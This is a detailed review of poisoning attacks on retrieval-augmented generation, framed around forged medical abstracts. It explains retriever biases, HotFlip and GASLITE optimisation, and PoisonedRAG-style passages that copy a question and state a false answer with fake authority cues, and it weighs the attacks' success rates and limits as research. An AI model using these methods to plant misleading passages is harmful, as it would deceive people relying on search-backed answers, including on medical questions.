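Dense retrievers tend to rank short documents higher, probably because they compress a whole passage into one embedding, so every sentence about something else reduces the influence of the sentence with the answer. This matters less in the many systems that split documents into passages of similar length, but an index of whole PubMed abstracts contains both short and long ones.

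Fayyaz and colleagues then combined several of the biases. One document repeated the name in the query but did not contain the answer, while the other contained the answer between two blocks of unrelated sentences. The best retriever they tested, ReasonIR-8B, ranked the document with the answer higher for only 8.0% of queries, and Contriever trained on MS MARCO did so for 0.8%. When the researchers added a sentence with a false answer to the first document, the retrievers ranked it above the document with the true answer every time.

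These figures overstate the danger for a medical collection because the unrelated sentences came from a different document, whereas the background and methods in a real abstract are at least on the same subject as its findings. But a typical abstract opens with background and gives its main finding near the end, where the position bias puts it at a disadvantage. A forger can arrange the text differently, although an abstract that strays too far from the usual format might catch an editor's attention.

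### Machine-written text

Dai and colleagues reported in 2024 that retrievers tend to rank machine-written text above human writing, which they called source bias. Such a bias matters because language models can now write a convincing abstract in seconds. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributed it to the low perplexity of machine-written text, meaning that a language model can predict its words more easily than those of human writing.

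Later tests showed that the preference for machine-written text depends on the retriever's training. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, mixed human-written passages with versions that Llama 2 had reworded without changing the meaning. Before any training on labelled queries, Contriever put the right human-written abstract first for 27.7% of SciFact queries and the right machine-written one first for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. The same reversal occurred on Natural Questions.

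*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a larger comparison of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. Retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels preferred machine-written passages in almost all cases. General-purpose embedding models, which many current products use, gave mixed results. GTE clearly favoured machine-written text on a collection of Covid-19 papers, while BGE showed no significant preference there. A third model, BCE, favoured human writing on most of the other datasets.

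Huang and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from the training data. The MS MARCO passages that annotators marked as relevant tend to be more predictable than the rest of the collection, and machine-written text also tends to be more predictable. A retriever that learns to associate predictability with relevance will give any predictable passage a higher score. This is plausible, but predictability itself can't explain much, since its correlation with the retrievers' scores was only about −0.02 to −0.03. When Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the retriever's own encoder, it agreed with relevance hardly more often than chance. The bias may depend on some other feature that fluent passages share.

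BM25 and similar methods show no consistent preference either way, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

All of these experiments compare passages with the same meaning, so they don't show that retrievers rank machine-written falsehoods above human-written truths. At most, some retrievers might score a forged abstract slightly higher because it is machine-written. As more scientists use language models to draft abstracts, genuine papers will get the same advantage.

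### Adding unrelated text to a copied question

Xian and colleagues found that retrievers return even text that has almost nothing to do with the question, such as an invented student's email address, if a copy of the question is placed before it. This worked in most of their tests, which covered 225 combinations of medical corpus, retriever, query set and added text.

They explain it by a property that they call orthogonal augmentation. Let f be the encoder, q the question and p the added text, and let q⊕p be the passage made by joining them. Adding p moves the embedding from f(q) to a new position. If v is that movement, then

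f(q⊕p) ≈ f(q) + v

Xian and colleagues observed that v is roughly perpendicular to f(q) when the embeddings of q and p are themselves close to perpendicular. The inner product of two perpendicular vectors is zero, so f(q)ᵀv ≈ 0. The passage's score for the question is therefore

f(q)ᵀf(q⊕p) ≈ f(q)ᵀf(q) + f(q)ᵀv ≈ f(q)ᵀf(q)

The passage scores about as well as an exact copy of the question would. The added text shifts the passage's embedding perpendicular to the question's embedding, which doesn't change their inner product.

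A high score helps an attacker only if genuine passages score lower, and they score much lower. Xian and colleagues took medical questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and used Contriever to find the five best matches for each in a set of medical textbooks. On average, the embeddings of these matches were about 71 degrees from the question's embedding and had an inner product of 0.98 with it, little more than a quarter of the 3.49 that a copy of the question would score.

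The margin was smaller for MedCPT, the retriever trained on PubMed searches. Its best matches lay about 48 degrees from the question and scored 66.2, while the question scored 125 when matched with itself. The margin may also be smaller in a collection that contains a paper on the exact question, since textbooks rarely have a passage devoted to one exam question.

A two-dimensional example shows when the effect holds and when it fails. The question's embedding is (2, 0), and an honest passage's embedding has length 2 and lies at 70 degrees to the question's. The attacker copies the question and adds text that moves the embedding straight up, by 2 in one case and by 6 in the other.

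| Passage | Embedding | Inner product with the question | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest passage | (0.68, 1.88) | 1.37 | 0.34 |
| Copied question with a small addition | (2, 2) | 4 | 0.71 |
| Copied question with a large addition | (2, 6) | 4 | 0.32 |

Under the inner product, both poisoned passages score 4, well above the unpoisoned one. The upward movement doesn't affect their scores because the question's embedding has no upward component. Under cosine similarity, the passage with the small addition still ranks above the unpoisoned one, but the passage with the large addition ranks below it because its embedding now points further away from the question's.

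With cosine similarity, the poisoned passage ranks below the honest one once the ratio of v's length to f(q)'s exceeds the tangent of the honest passage's angle to the question. That ratio is about 2.7 at 70 degrees but only 1.1 at 48 degrees, the average angle for MedCPT's best matches. An attacker therefore has much less room to add text after the question when the retriever finds close matches.

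The effect also weakens if v is at slightly more than 90 degrees to the question. If the large addition in the example moved the embedding at 99 degrees to the question, the inner product would fall from 4 to about 2.1, which is still higher than the honest passage's.

That angle is realistic. In the table that Xian and colleagues present as verification, the mean angle between v and f(q) ranges from 92.5 to 99.1 degrees for Contriever and from 95.9 to 98.9 degrees for MedCPT. The same table gives positive mean inner products for those movements, between 0.05 and 0.13 for Contriever, which is puzzling because two vectors more than 90 degrees apart have a negative inner product. The mean could still be positive if a few large positive values outweighed many small negative ones, but the narrow spreads make that unlikely. Perhaps the table lists the inner products without their signs.

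The table therefore supports only "roughly perpendicular", which is enough for the attack. A shift of 0.13 is about 4% of 2.95, the score that the questions in that test got when compared with themselves, so the poisoned passage would keep nearly all of its score whichever sign is correct.

Geometry gives another reason to expect angles slightly above 90 degrees. A perpendicular movement always makes an embedding longer, because the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than its other sides. Xian and colleagues found that Contriever's embeddings get longer as the text gets longer, but MedCPT's don't. If the length stays fixed, the embedding can only rotate, and any rotation away from the question's embedding lowers the inner product a little. The same is true of every system that scales its embeddings to a standard length to use cosine similarity.

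Orthogonal augmentation has also been observed in encoders but not proved. The movement was close to perpendicular even for one group of added texts whose inner product with the question was 2.75, nearly as high as the question's 2.95 with itself, so the condition that Xian and colleagues state may not be necessary. The pattern also cannot hold for additions of every length. Fayyaz and colleagues found that a document's average score falls as it gets longer, which suggests that a copied question adds less to the score in front of a full-length abstract than in front of one or two sentences.

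The derivation also assumes that one encoder handles both questions and passages, as in Contriever. MedCPT and the system of Karpukhin and colleagues use a separate encoder for each. A question copied into a passage then scores E_q(q)ᵀE_p(q), which is not necessarily high, because training rewards matching a question to its answer rather than to itself.

A forged abstract about antibiotics and colds depends on this property much less than an email address does. Its subject already brings it close to the question, and if genuine passages are often 50 to 70 degrees away, it can outrank them without being very close.

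## Passages optimised against the retriever

A forged abstract can rank highly because of its topic. In their 2023 attack, Zhong and colleagues instead had a program search for the string of tokens that scored highest against as many questions as possible, regardless of meaning.

### How the search works

The attacker starts with a sample of questions Q, such as the training questions of Natural Questions, and looks for the passage a with the highest average score:

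(1/|Q|) Σ_q E_q(q)ᵀE_p(a)

A passage's average inner product with a set of question embeddings equals its inner product with their mean, q̄. The attacker is therefore maximising q̄ᵀE_p(a), where E_p(a) is the embedding of the adversarial passage a. The best passage has an embedding with a large norm that points towards q̄.

Optimising a passage against the retriever is hard because text can only change one whole token at a time. It would be easy if a passage could be any list of numbers. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) calculate in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* that a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens allows about 10¹³⁵ passages of 30 tokens, far too many to try.

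Zhong and colleagues narrowed the choice with HotFlip, a method from 2018 for fooling text classifiers. Inside the encoder, each token t has its own embedding e_t. The gradient ∇ records how quickly the passage's score rises as that embedding moves in each direction. Replacing t with another token t′ should therefore change the score by about

(e_t′ − e_t)ᵀ ∇ sim(q,a)

If the gradient is (3, −1) and the current token's embedding is (0, 1), a replacement at (1, 0) should raise the score by 4, and one at (1, 2) should raise it by 2. One matrix multiplication gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary.

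The estimate is rough because it treats the score as linear, and a swap can be a large change. In a test by Su and colleagues, it ranked the best replacement first only 9% of the time, but in the top ten 58% of the time. Zhong and colleagues therefore used the estimate only to pick 100 candidates, then computed the real score of each and kept the best. They ran 5,000 such steps for each 50-token passage.

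A single passage's embedding cannot be close to the embeddings of questions about everything, so Zhong and colleagues sorted the questions into groups and built one passage for each group. They used k-means, which puts each embedding in the group whose average is nearest. The passage for a group of basketball questions included the words "bulls" and "russell", along with "cinematography", "bracelet" and "parades".

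### How many questions the passages captured

The table gives the retrieval success rate on Natural Questions, measured over the top 20 results for questions the attacker had not seen. The reproduced figures come from Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), who reran the original code for *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. DPR is Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, and ANCE is another retriever trained on labelled questions.

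| Retriever | 1 passage, original | 1 passage, reproduced | 50 passages, original | 50 passages, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever trained on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 48.4% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| DPR trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 7.0% |
| DPR trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |

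One optimised passage in a corpus of 2.7 million was enough for the attack to succeed on most questions with Contriever, which was trained without labelled data. In the original results, a single passage almost never worked against the four retrievers trained on labelled data. But with 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, the attack succeeded on at least half of the questions for every retriever.

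The reproduction got very different results for the fine-tuned Contriever. Li and colleagues suspect that the original 0.5% is a typo, but one typo would not explain why their figures for this retriever were higher in all six settings they compared. With 50 passages on MS MARCO, they got 95.3%, compared with 34.9% in the original paper. Training on labelled questions seems to have protected Contriever much less than the original paper suggests. DPR and ANCE resisted attacks with a single passage in both studies.

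Passages built for one kind of question also worked on others. Zhong and colleagues added 50 of them to TREC-COVID, a collection of 171,000 medical papers. Passages optimised on Natural Questions captured 45 of the collection's 50 queries (90%), and passages optimised on MS MARCO captured all 50, although neither set was written for questions about the pandemic.

The retriever in that test was Contriever, which gives higher scores to passages with longer embeddings. In a related experiment, Li and colleagues measured an average embedding length of 8.51 for optimised passages and 1.69 for ordinary ones. This difference would explain why the subject mattered so little. For Dragon+, a newer retriever that resisted this attack, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65. The TREC-COVID result is therefore better evidence about Contriever than about medical search in general.

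Zhong and colleagues also tested whether an optimised passage could include a chosen message. They fixed a false sentence about chemtrails at the start and optimised only the tokens after it. On Contriever, one such passage reached the top 20 for 11.7% of Natural Questions queries, and at least one of ten did so for 59.6%. They conclude that users would see the message after two or three queries, which assumes that users look through all 20 results. A RAG system that gives the model only five passages would presumably include the message less often.

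### Where the attack fails

These passages are gibberish, so a person would spot them at a glance and a simple filter based on word predictability would catch them. They also contain no claims, which is why they hardly changed any answers when Zou and colleagues tested them.

The passages rarely work on any retriever other than the one they were built for. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% when they moved passages between similar models, such as Contriever and its fine-tuned version, and no success between unrelated ones. In the 2025 reproduction, which tested seven retrievers, most of the transfer rates were 0.0%. The search exploits the way one network responds to particular tokens, and other networks respond to those tokens differently. An attacker who doesn't know which retriever a system uses would have to guess which one to build passages for.

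None of the passages optimised for Contriever reached BM25's top 20. Zhong and colleagues then optimised passages against BM25 and got strings such as "what" repeated 50 times, which also failed. A varied group of questions shares little besides common words, which BM25 gives little weight. These results show resistance only to passages aimed at many questions at once, because a passage aimed at one question can contain that question's rare words, which would raise its BM25 score.

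ColBERT, a retriever that stores a separate embedding for each token, was in between. Fifty passages captured 11.5% of the questions, or 20.1% when the passages were 250 tokens long.

### Better searches

Building one passage originally took about four hours on a graphics processor. Li and colleagues cut this to 15 minutes by scoring each candidate against the average question embedding instead of against every question. The two methods are equivalent for an inner product, so it makes sense that success rates stayed roughly the same.

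They also tested an attack that doesn't require knowing any of the questions. The search instead targets the average embedding of a group of passages from the corpus. Adding adversarial passages equal to 0.01% of two small collections, about one passage in one and six in the other, captured more than 80% of queries on both versions of Contriever but had little effect on DPR or Dragon+.

Su and colleagues improved the choice of swaps. HotFlip picks a random position in the passage and tries many tokens there, and it can waste time returning to a position where no swap helps. Their method, approximate greedy gradient descent, tries the few most promising tokens at every position and moves down the list if none of them raises the score. With one passage, this raised the success rate against ANCE on Natural Questions from 65.7% to 80.9%.

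Su and colleagues got those rates by searching random samples of 10,000 passages rather than the full 2.7 million. Reaching the top 20 is much easier with so few competitors, so the rates are not directly comparable with the much lower 1.0% in the table above. On Contriever, the new method did only slightly better than HotFlip (92.5% against 91.1%), and even random swaps reached 80.2%.

Their medical results have the same limitation. With Contriever as the retriever, a single passage optimised on general questions was retrieved for about half of the queries on NFCorpus, a medical collection, and for 23% to 29% of the scientific claims in SciFact. With DPR, the figure was less than 3%.

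In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li and Lupart (2025) and two co-authors avoided swapping tokens altogether. They start from a genuine document d, alter the embeddings of its tokens, and use a second network to turn the result back into text. The alteration φ minimises

L = MSE(φ(e_d), e_d) − min(CE, 5)

The first term, the mean squared difference between the new and old embeddings, keeps the new document close to the original in embedding space. The second, a cross-entropy, grows as the wording diverges from the original's, and is capped at 5 to keep it from outweighing the first. The resulting document ranks near the original but no longer contains its information.

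Li and Lupart's method needs no questions and took about two minutes per document on Natural Questions, compared with ten for the accelerated HotFlip. Its documents reached the top 10 less often on all six datasets (49% against 77% on Natural Questions, for instance), though Li and Lupart describe the two methods as comparable in success. Its text is much more predictable to a language model but is still nonsense. Nonsense suits the stated goal of filling search results with useless documents, but doesn't help anyone who wants to spread a particular falsehood.

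### Attaching a message to optimised text

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) came closer to that goal in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*. Each passage in their attack, GASLITE, is a readable message followed by about 100 optimised tokens. GASLITE swaps several tokens per round and averages the gradient over many slightly different versions of the passage to make the estimate more reliable. It also checks that the chosen tokens stay the same when written out as text and read back in. Zhong and colleagues' method skips this check, and some of its passages turn into quite different tokens once they are in a real corpus.

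They tested nine retrievers on MS MARCO at three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, the attacker knows the exact query. In the middle one, the attacker targets queries about one concept, such as Harry Potter, mortgages or vaccines, and has seen half of those queries. In the hardest, the queries can be about anything. The table gives the share of queries with a poisoned passage in the top 10 for six of the retrievers.

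| Retriever | Scoring | One known question, 1 passage | One concept, 10 passages | Any subject, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Inner product | 100% | 100% | 93.6% |
| E5 | Cosine | 100% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | Inner product | 100% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| MPNet, inner-product version | Inner product | 100% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 100% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| MPNet, cosine version | Cosine | 100% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

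Contriever, which much of this literature attacks, is an outlier. Other retrievers are hard to fool across all subjects but fairly easy to fool on a single subject. Comparing the two MPNet versions suggests that cosine similarity makes a retriever harder to fool, but E5 also uses it and was easier to fool on a single concept than ANCE. Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that E5 is easier to attack because its embeddings point in a narrow range of directions, so one passage can be near many questions.

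Passages optimised against one retriever again rarely worked against others, but some transferred within families, including between the two Contrievers and between E5 and Arctic, which was trained on top of E5. Keeping the exact model secret is therefore a weaker protection if the attacker can guess its family.

The passages also worked in a real application. Ben-Tov and Sharif inserted ten of them, each opening with a hostile sentence about Harry Potter, into the text of the seven novels. They then loaded the novels into OpenWebUI, a chat program that uses MiniLM for retrieval. A poisoned passage reached the top 3 results for 65% of 20 questions, compared with 5% for the hostile sentence alone, and 35% of the replies turned negative about the character.

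### Current embedding models

Most retrievers in these studies are small networks from before 2024. Many current ones are adapted from large language models, and Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) attacked several of these with HotFlip in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*. Fifty adversarial passages captured 94.8% of Natural Questions queries on Contriever, but 21.2% on BGE-M3, 5.2% on Qwen3-Embedding-8B and none on GTE. On HotpotQA, the figures were 99.5%, 55.0%, 11.0% and zero respectively. Larger models in the Qwen3 family tended to resist the attack better.

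These numbers do not prove that the models are safe, because HotFlip is a weaker optimiser than GASLITE and the questions covered all subjects. Ben-Tov and Sharif used GASLITE against the smallest Qwen3-Embedding model, targeting one concept at a time. Ten passages reached the top 10 for 43.0% of queries on average, and for 40.1% of those about vaccines. GTE's perfect score is unexplained because its developers have not published the details of its training.

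In the 2026 comparison of eight retrievers, passages that Li and colleagues built for one retriever succeeded against any other less than 1% of the time. Li and colleagues did not test attackers who first train a model to imitate the target retriever, an approach that could work much better.

Some attackers may not need the model's parameters. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for optimising text, includes a version of the attack for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which is only available as an online service. The attack makes random changes to a passage and keeps those that bring its embedding closer to the average question embedding, rather than following gradients. Its developers believe it is the strongest poisoning attack yet tested on a proprietary embedding model.

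### What carries over to readable documents

Optimisation is mainly useful for getting one passage retrieved for many questions. A forged abstract about antibiotics and colds only has to be retrieved for one question and its rewordings, and tests by Ben-Tov and Sharif show how well plain text can rank without optimisation.

Readable text did badly when the attack targeted questions about a whole concept. The researchers had a language model summarise the best search results for each group of questions, then attached the summaries to their message. On E5, these passages reached the top 10 for 18% of Harry Potter questions and 2% of mortgage questions, compared with 81% and 72% for optimised text. When the attack targeted a single known question, attaching a copy of that question worked in 59% of cases on E5 and in every case on Qwen3-Embedding.

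A passage on the right subject is not always retrieved. Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and added ten copies of an advertisement for it to the corpus. None reached the top 10 for any test question about buying a phone, but with optimised text attached, the advertisements did so for 76.2% of the questions. However, the advertisement answered none of the questions, while other passages in the corpus answered such questions directly. A forged abstract that reports a result on the question asked is more like those passages than like the advertisement.

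The attack's weaknesses mostly don't apply to a forged abstract either. Its rank depends on its meaning, which different retrievers represent in broadly similar ways, so it should work on systems the forger has never examined. Li and Lupart found some support for this by accident. In their tests, the documents that transferred best to other retrievers came from a crude baseline that replaced 30% of a relevant document's tokens at random. Newer embedding models might even rank a forged abstract higher than older ones did, since they are better at finding text that addresses a question.

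Better optimisation also adds little once a passage states its claim in prose. Su and colleagues replaced HotFlip with their own search in the white-box version of Zou and colleagues' attack and compared the two on seven language models and two datasets. The answer success rate changed by −2 to +5 percentage points.

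## Passages that are retrieved and also change the answer

Gibberish optimised against a retriever can reach the top-k for many questions, but it contains no answer for the language model to repeat. In PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues first posted in 2024, each passage targets a single question and states a false answer to it in ordinary prose.

### Two conditions for each passage

The attacker wants as many target questions as possible to return their target answers. Zou and colleagues considered searching for suitable text with gradients, as HotFlip does. But the attacker may not have the language model's parameters, the computation would be expensive, and text tuned to one model may not work on another. They therefore replaced the overall problem with two requirements for each poisoned passage P, where Q is the target question and R the target answer:

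Retrieval condition: P ∈ top-k(Q; D ∪ Γ)

Generation condition: LLM(Q; P) = R

The retrieval condition requires P to be among the k best matches for Q once the poisoned passages Γ are in the corpus D. This is necessary because a passage outside the top k never reaches the model. The generation condition is more of an approximation, because it tests the model with P alone. In a real system, the model receives P with other passages and may answer from genuine text instead, even if it repeats P's claim when given no other evidence.

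Zou and colleagues built each passage from two pieces of text, P = S ⊕ I, because a copy of the question alone would easily meet the retrieval condition but contains no answer. S makes the whole passage match the question, and I states the false claim in about 30 words written by GPT-4. The researchers checked that a model gave the target answer with I as its only context, and had GPT-4 try again if it didn't. This took fewer than three attempts on average.

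In the black-box setting, S is a copy of the question, on the reasoning that no other text is as similar to the question. In the white-box setting, the attacker starts from that copy and changes its tokens to maximise sim(Q, S ⊕ I).

The experiments used 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, all with short factual answers. The corpora held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, and the attacker added five passages per question. The retriever passed its top five results to the language model. Without an attack, Google's PaLM 2 answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly. With the black-box passages in the corpus, it gave the attacker's target answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of them, and GPT-4 did so for 97%, 93% and 92%. Both models date from 2023, and Google no longer offers PaLM 2.

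Knowing the retriever hardly helped the attacker. The white-box attack on PaLM 2 succeeded for 97%, 94% and 90% of the questions in the three collections, slightly less often than the black-box attack in two of them. Zou and colleagues suspect that the optimisation slightly changes the text's meaning, and that the intact copy of the question used in the black-box attack may also make the model more likely to give the target answer.

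The black-box passages appeared in the results for 0.3% of 1,000 other questions from Natural Questions and changed none of the answers. An operator who tested the system with a sample of ordinary questions would probably not notice the attack.

### What each part contributes

Zou and colleagues also inserted each kind of text separately. Each cell in the table gives the share of the top five places that the inserted texts filled, followed by the answer success rate with PaLM 2.

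| Inserted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100%, 3% | 100%, 6% | 100%, 2% |
| Gibberish optimised against the retriever | 99%, 1% | 100%, 1% | 97%, 3% |
| Gibberish optimised against a language model | 0%, 2% | 0%, 1% | 0%, 2% |
| Plain false text, without the question | 48%, 69% | 99%, 100% | 36%, 57% |
| The question followed by false text | 96%, 97% | 100%, 99% | 89%, 91% |

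The paper gives the first figure as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned passages that the system retrieves). With five passages inserted and five retrieved, precision and recall are equal, so F1 is the share of the five retrieved passages that are poisoned.

Copies of the question filled all five retrieved places but had almost no effect on the answers. Gibberish optimised against a language model also failed, because it never reached the top five.

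A separate test helps to explain how plain false text could succeed on 69% of questions while filling only 48% of the top-five places. Zou and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned passages among the five that PaLM 2 received. On Natural Questions, one poisoned passage produced the target answer 48% of the time, two did so 76% of the time, three 84%, four 90% and five 100%. Most of the effect comes from the first two passages. If each plain false text had an independent 48% chance of reaching the top five, the expected success rate would be about 73%, close to the measured 69%. This estimate is rough because the passages in the separate test also contained the question.

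Plain false text is the best stand-in for an ordinary false document, because someone forging an abstract about antibiotics and colds would not normally open it with a patient's exact words, though a title phrased as a question could come close. The plain text still gives the attacker an advantage, because all 30 of its words go toward stating the target answer, while most of a real abstract covers background and methods. The attacker also gets five versions of the text for every question.

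Copying the question is sometimes unnecessary, as HotpotQA shows. Its questions usually name people, places or works, so a short passage that answers one probably repeats most of its distinctive words. *POISONCRAFT* (2025), another poisoning attack, likewise found Natural Questions much harder to attack than HotpotQA. In this respect, a medical question about a named drug and disease may be more like a HotpotQA question, and a vague question about tiredness more like one from Natural Questions.

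### Known questions, short answers and five places

Rewording a question does little to stop PoisonedRAG. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the exact question, which *POISONCRAFT* treats as a practical weakness because real users phrase the same question in many ways. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions after the black-box passages were in the corpus, the answer success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Dense retrievers are built to match different wordings of the same question, which helps the attacker here.

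Earlier conversation makes more of a difference. *One Shot Dominance* (2025), a paper on single-passage attacks, placed three rounds of related dialogue before each target question. With GPT-3.5 answering, the success rate of a PoisonedRAG passage on Natural Questions dropped from 54% to 24%. The paper suggests that the dialogue contained support for the correct answer. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) also found weaker attacks in conversations, but attributes this to retrieval. Its system rewrites each question using the conversation before searching, and the rewritten question matches the poisoned passages less well. Both explanations could be right, since the two systems handle the conversation differently.

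The tests also favour the attacker by requiring short answers. Zou and colleagues chose questions answered by a single fact because these are easy to score, and they told the model to give a short answer based on the retrieved passages. Zhang, Xin and colleagues asked for only the final answer, without explanation. A model that follows such instructions has little room to say that its sources disagree.

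In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 was asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*. It replied that John Williams wrote it in an alternate universe, as the poisoned passage said, but that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in reality. The automatic scoring counted this as a successful attack because the reply contained the name John Williams, but human checkers did not.

The attack also works on at least one other kind of task. When PaLM 2 had to decide whether retrieved text supported or refuted a claim, black-box passages produced the attacker's verdict for 97 of 100 claims. However, this task still allows only a few possible answers. *One Shot Dominance* lists open-ended questions and reasoning tasks as untested, and a patient's question about treatment is often both open-ended and dependent on reasoning.

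The number of poisoned passages matters more than either of these, because there are five of them and the model receives only five passages. When all five are retrieved, the model sees no genuine evidence, so the experiment is weak evidence of how it would choose between true and false passages. The 48% success rate for one poisoned passage among five is more informative. Retrieving more passages also weakens the attack, but with 50 passages in the context, at most five of them poisoned, it still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions, down from 99%.

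Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examined the top five results for 50 questions from Natural Questions before any attack. For most questions, fewer than three of the five passages supported the correct answer. A single poisoned passage may therefore be contradicted by only one or two others, while the rest cover related subjects.

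### Attacks with a single passage

Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed their attack, CorruptRAG, for an attacker who can add only one passage per question. The passage starts with a copy of the question, as in PoisonedRAG, then gives a false answer and describes the correct one as out of date. This is meant to discredit the genuine passages retrieved with it. One version of the attack uses a fixed template, and in the other a language model rewrites the same content as ordinary prose.

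Using one passage each, PoisonedRAG produced the target answer for 52% to 69% of Natural Questions items across four OpenAI models, and CorruptRAG for 85% to 97%. Both attacks have an F1 of 0.33, the highest possible with one passage, because a single passage can fill only one of the five retrieved places, which limits precision to 0.2 even when recall is 1.

*One Shot Dominance* presents AuthChain, an attack whose passage covers every person, place and relationship in the question without copying the question itself, so that the text reads like a complete chain of evidence. The passage also claims the backing of a respected institution and includes a recent date. Across six language models, one such passage produced the target answer for an average of 87.0% of questions on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions.

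The same paper has perhaps the most realistic test of an ordinary false document. The researchers selected 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval. They replaced the correct answer in genuine documents with a false one, then mixed the edited documents with correct ones. GPT-4o gave the false answer to 17.9% of the questions when half of the documents were correct, and to 2.5% when three-quarters were correct. For the older GPT-3.5, the rates were 37.6% and 7.6%.

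The results changed when the false documents had authority cues, in this case an institution's endorsement and a recent date. They then misled GPT-4o on 55.5% of the questions when half of the documents were correct, and still on 46.1% when three-quarters were. This is worrying for medicine because a forged paper also names a university, a journal and a year. But the genuine abstracts in a medical corpus have such cues too, whereas the genuine documents in this test were general reference text, so the cues would presumably give a forged abstract less of an advantage than they gave the false documents here.

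*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) combines several of these features. Its passages present the false answer as an update to established knowledge. They acknowledge the old answer, describe invented events that supposedly overturned it, and claim that several authorities now agree on the new one. Models gave the false answer to 61% to 91% of questions, depending on the collection and the model.

| Test on Natural Questions, one passage per question | Models | PoisonedRAG | Newer attack |
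|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Four OpenAI models | 52–69% | 85–97% (CorruptRAG) |
| *One Shot Dominance* | Six models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek | 44–67% | 74–81% (AuthChain) |
| Lu and colleagues | Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | 30–46% | 86–91% (ToxicRAG) |

The ToxicRAG figures need the most caution, as Lu and colleagues largely acknowledge. Their corpus for Natural Questions held only 115 to 127 genuine passages, compared with 2.7 million in the full collection, so a poisoned passage could easily reach the top five. On MS MARCO, where they indexed about 9,100 genuine passages, a poisoned passage reached the top five for only 66% of questions, and ToxicRAG beat the best rival attack by at most four percentage points.

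They also ran each test only once, and their results differ considerably between runs. ToxicRAG succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions items with Llama 3 8B and one retriever in the main comparison, but on 71% with the same combination in a later comparison of retrievers. That gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over its closest rival on any collection, so the ranking of the newest attacks is unsettled.

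The three papers agree more closely on a more basic result, that a single passage that copies the question and states a false answer works roughly a third to two-thirds of the time on Natural Questions. A passage that also gives the model a reason to reject the correct answer works considerably more often. The persuasive features are ordinary ones that people use on each other, such as new evidence against old advice, an institutional source and a recent date. A genuine correction to the medical literature would have all of them, so a model that ignored them would be worse at following legitimate updates.

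### Newer models and fuller corpora

Zhang, Xin and colleagues reran 13 poisoning attacks with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They also built two larger versions of each collection by adding passages that support the correct answers. The table shows the answer success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG in the original paper and in the rerun.

| Collection | Original, PaLM 2 | Rerun, GPT-4o-mini | Rerun, more correct passages | Rerun, many more correct passages |
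|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97% | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| MS MARCO | 91% | 81% | 30% | 8% |

Retrieval does not explain the fall from 97% to 62% on Natural Questions, because the poisoned passages still filled 96% of the top five places. GPT-4o-mini nevertheless answered 27% of the questions correctly. Most of these answers presumably came from its training, though some may have come from poisoned passages that mentioned the correct answer. Zou and colleagues had already noticed this flaw in a passage that gave the usual name of a chemical ion before giving a false one.

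Differences in method may also explain part of the fall. Zhang, Xin and colleagues chose their own target questions, ranked passages by cosine similarity instead of dot product, and had a language model judge the answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used the same answering model and retriever, and their single PoisonedRAG passage succeeded on 69% of Natural Questions items. One passage should not succeed more often than five, so the most likely explanation is that the choice of questions and scoring can move these rates by ten points or so, which makes small differences between papers meaningless.

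The drop in attack success in the fuller collections is much too large to explain that way. With the smaller addition of correct passages, poisoned passages still filled 48% of the top five on Natural Questions, but the target answer appeared for only 11% of questions. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, plain false text filled the same share and succeeded on 69%. The models and several settings differ between the two experiments, but so do the other passages in the top five. In the fuller collection, most of them gave the correct answer, while in the original one, most did not settle the question.

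CorruptRAG held up better. The version in ordinary prose still succeeded on 50% of Natural Questions items after the smaller addition and on 20% after the larger one. On MS MARCO it succeeded on 44% even in the fullest collection. Calling the correct answer outdated evidently still has some effect when several passages give that answer.

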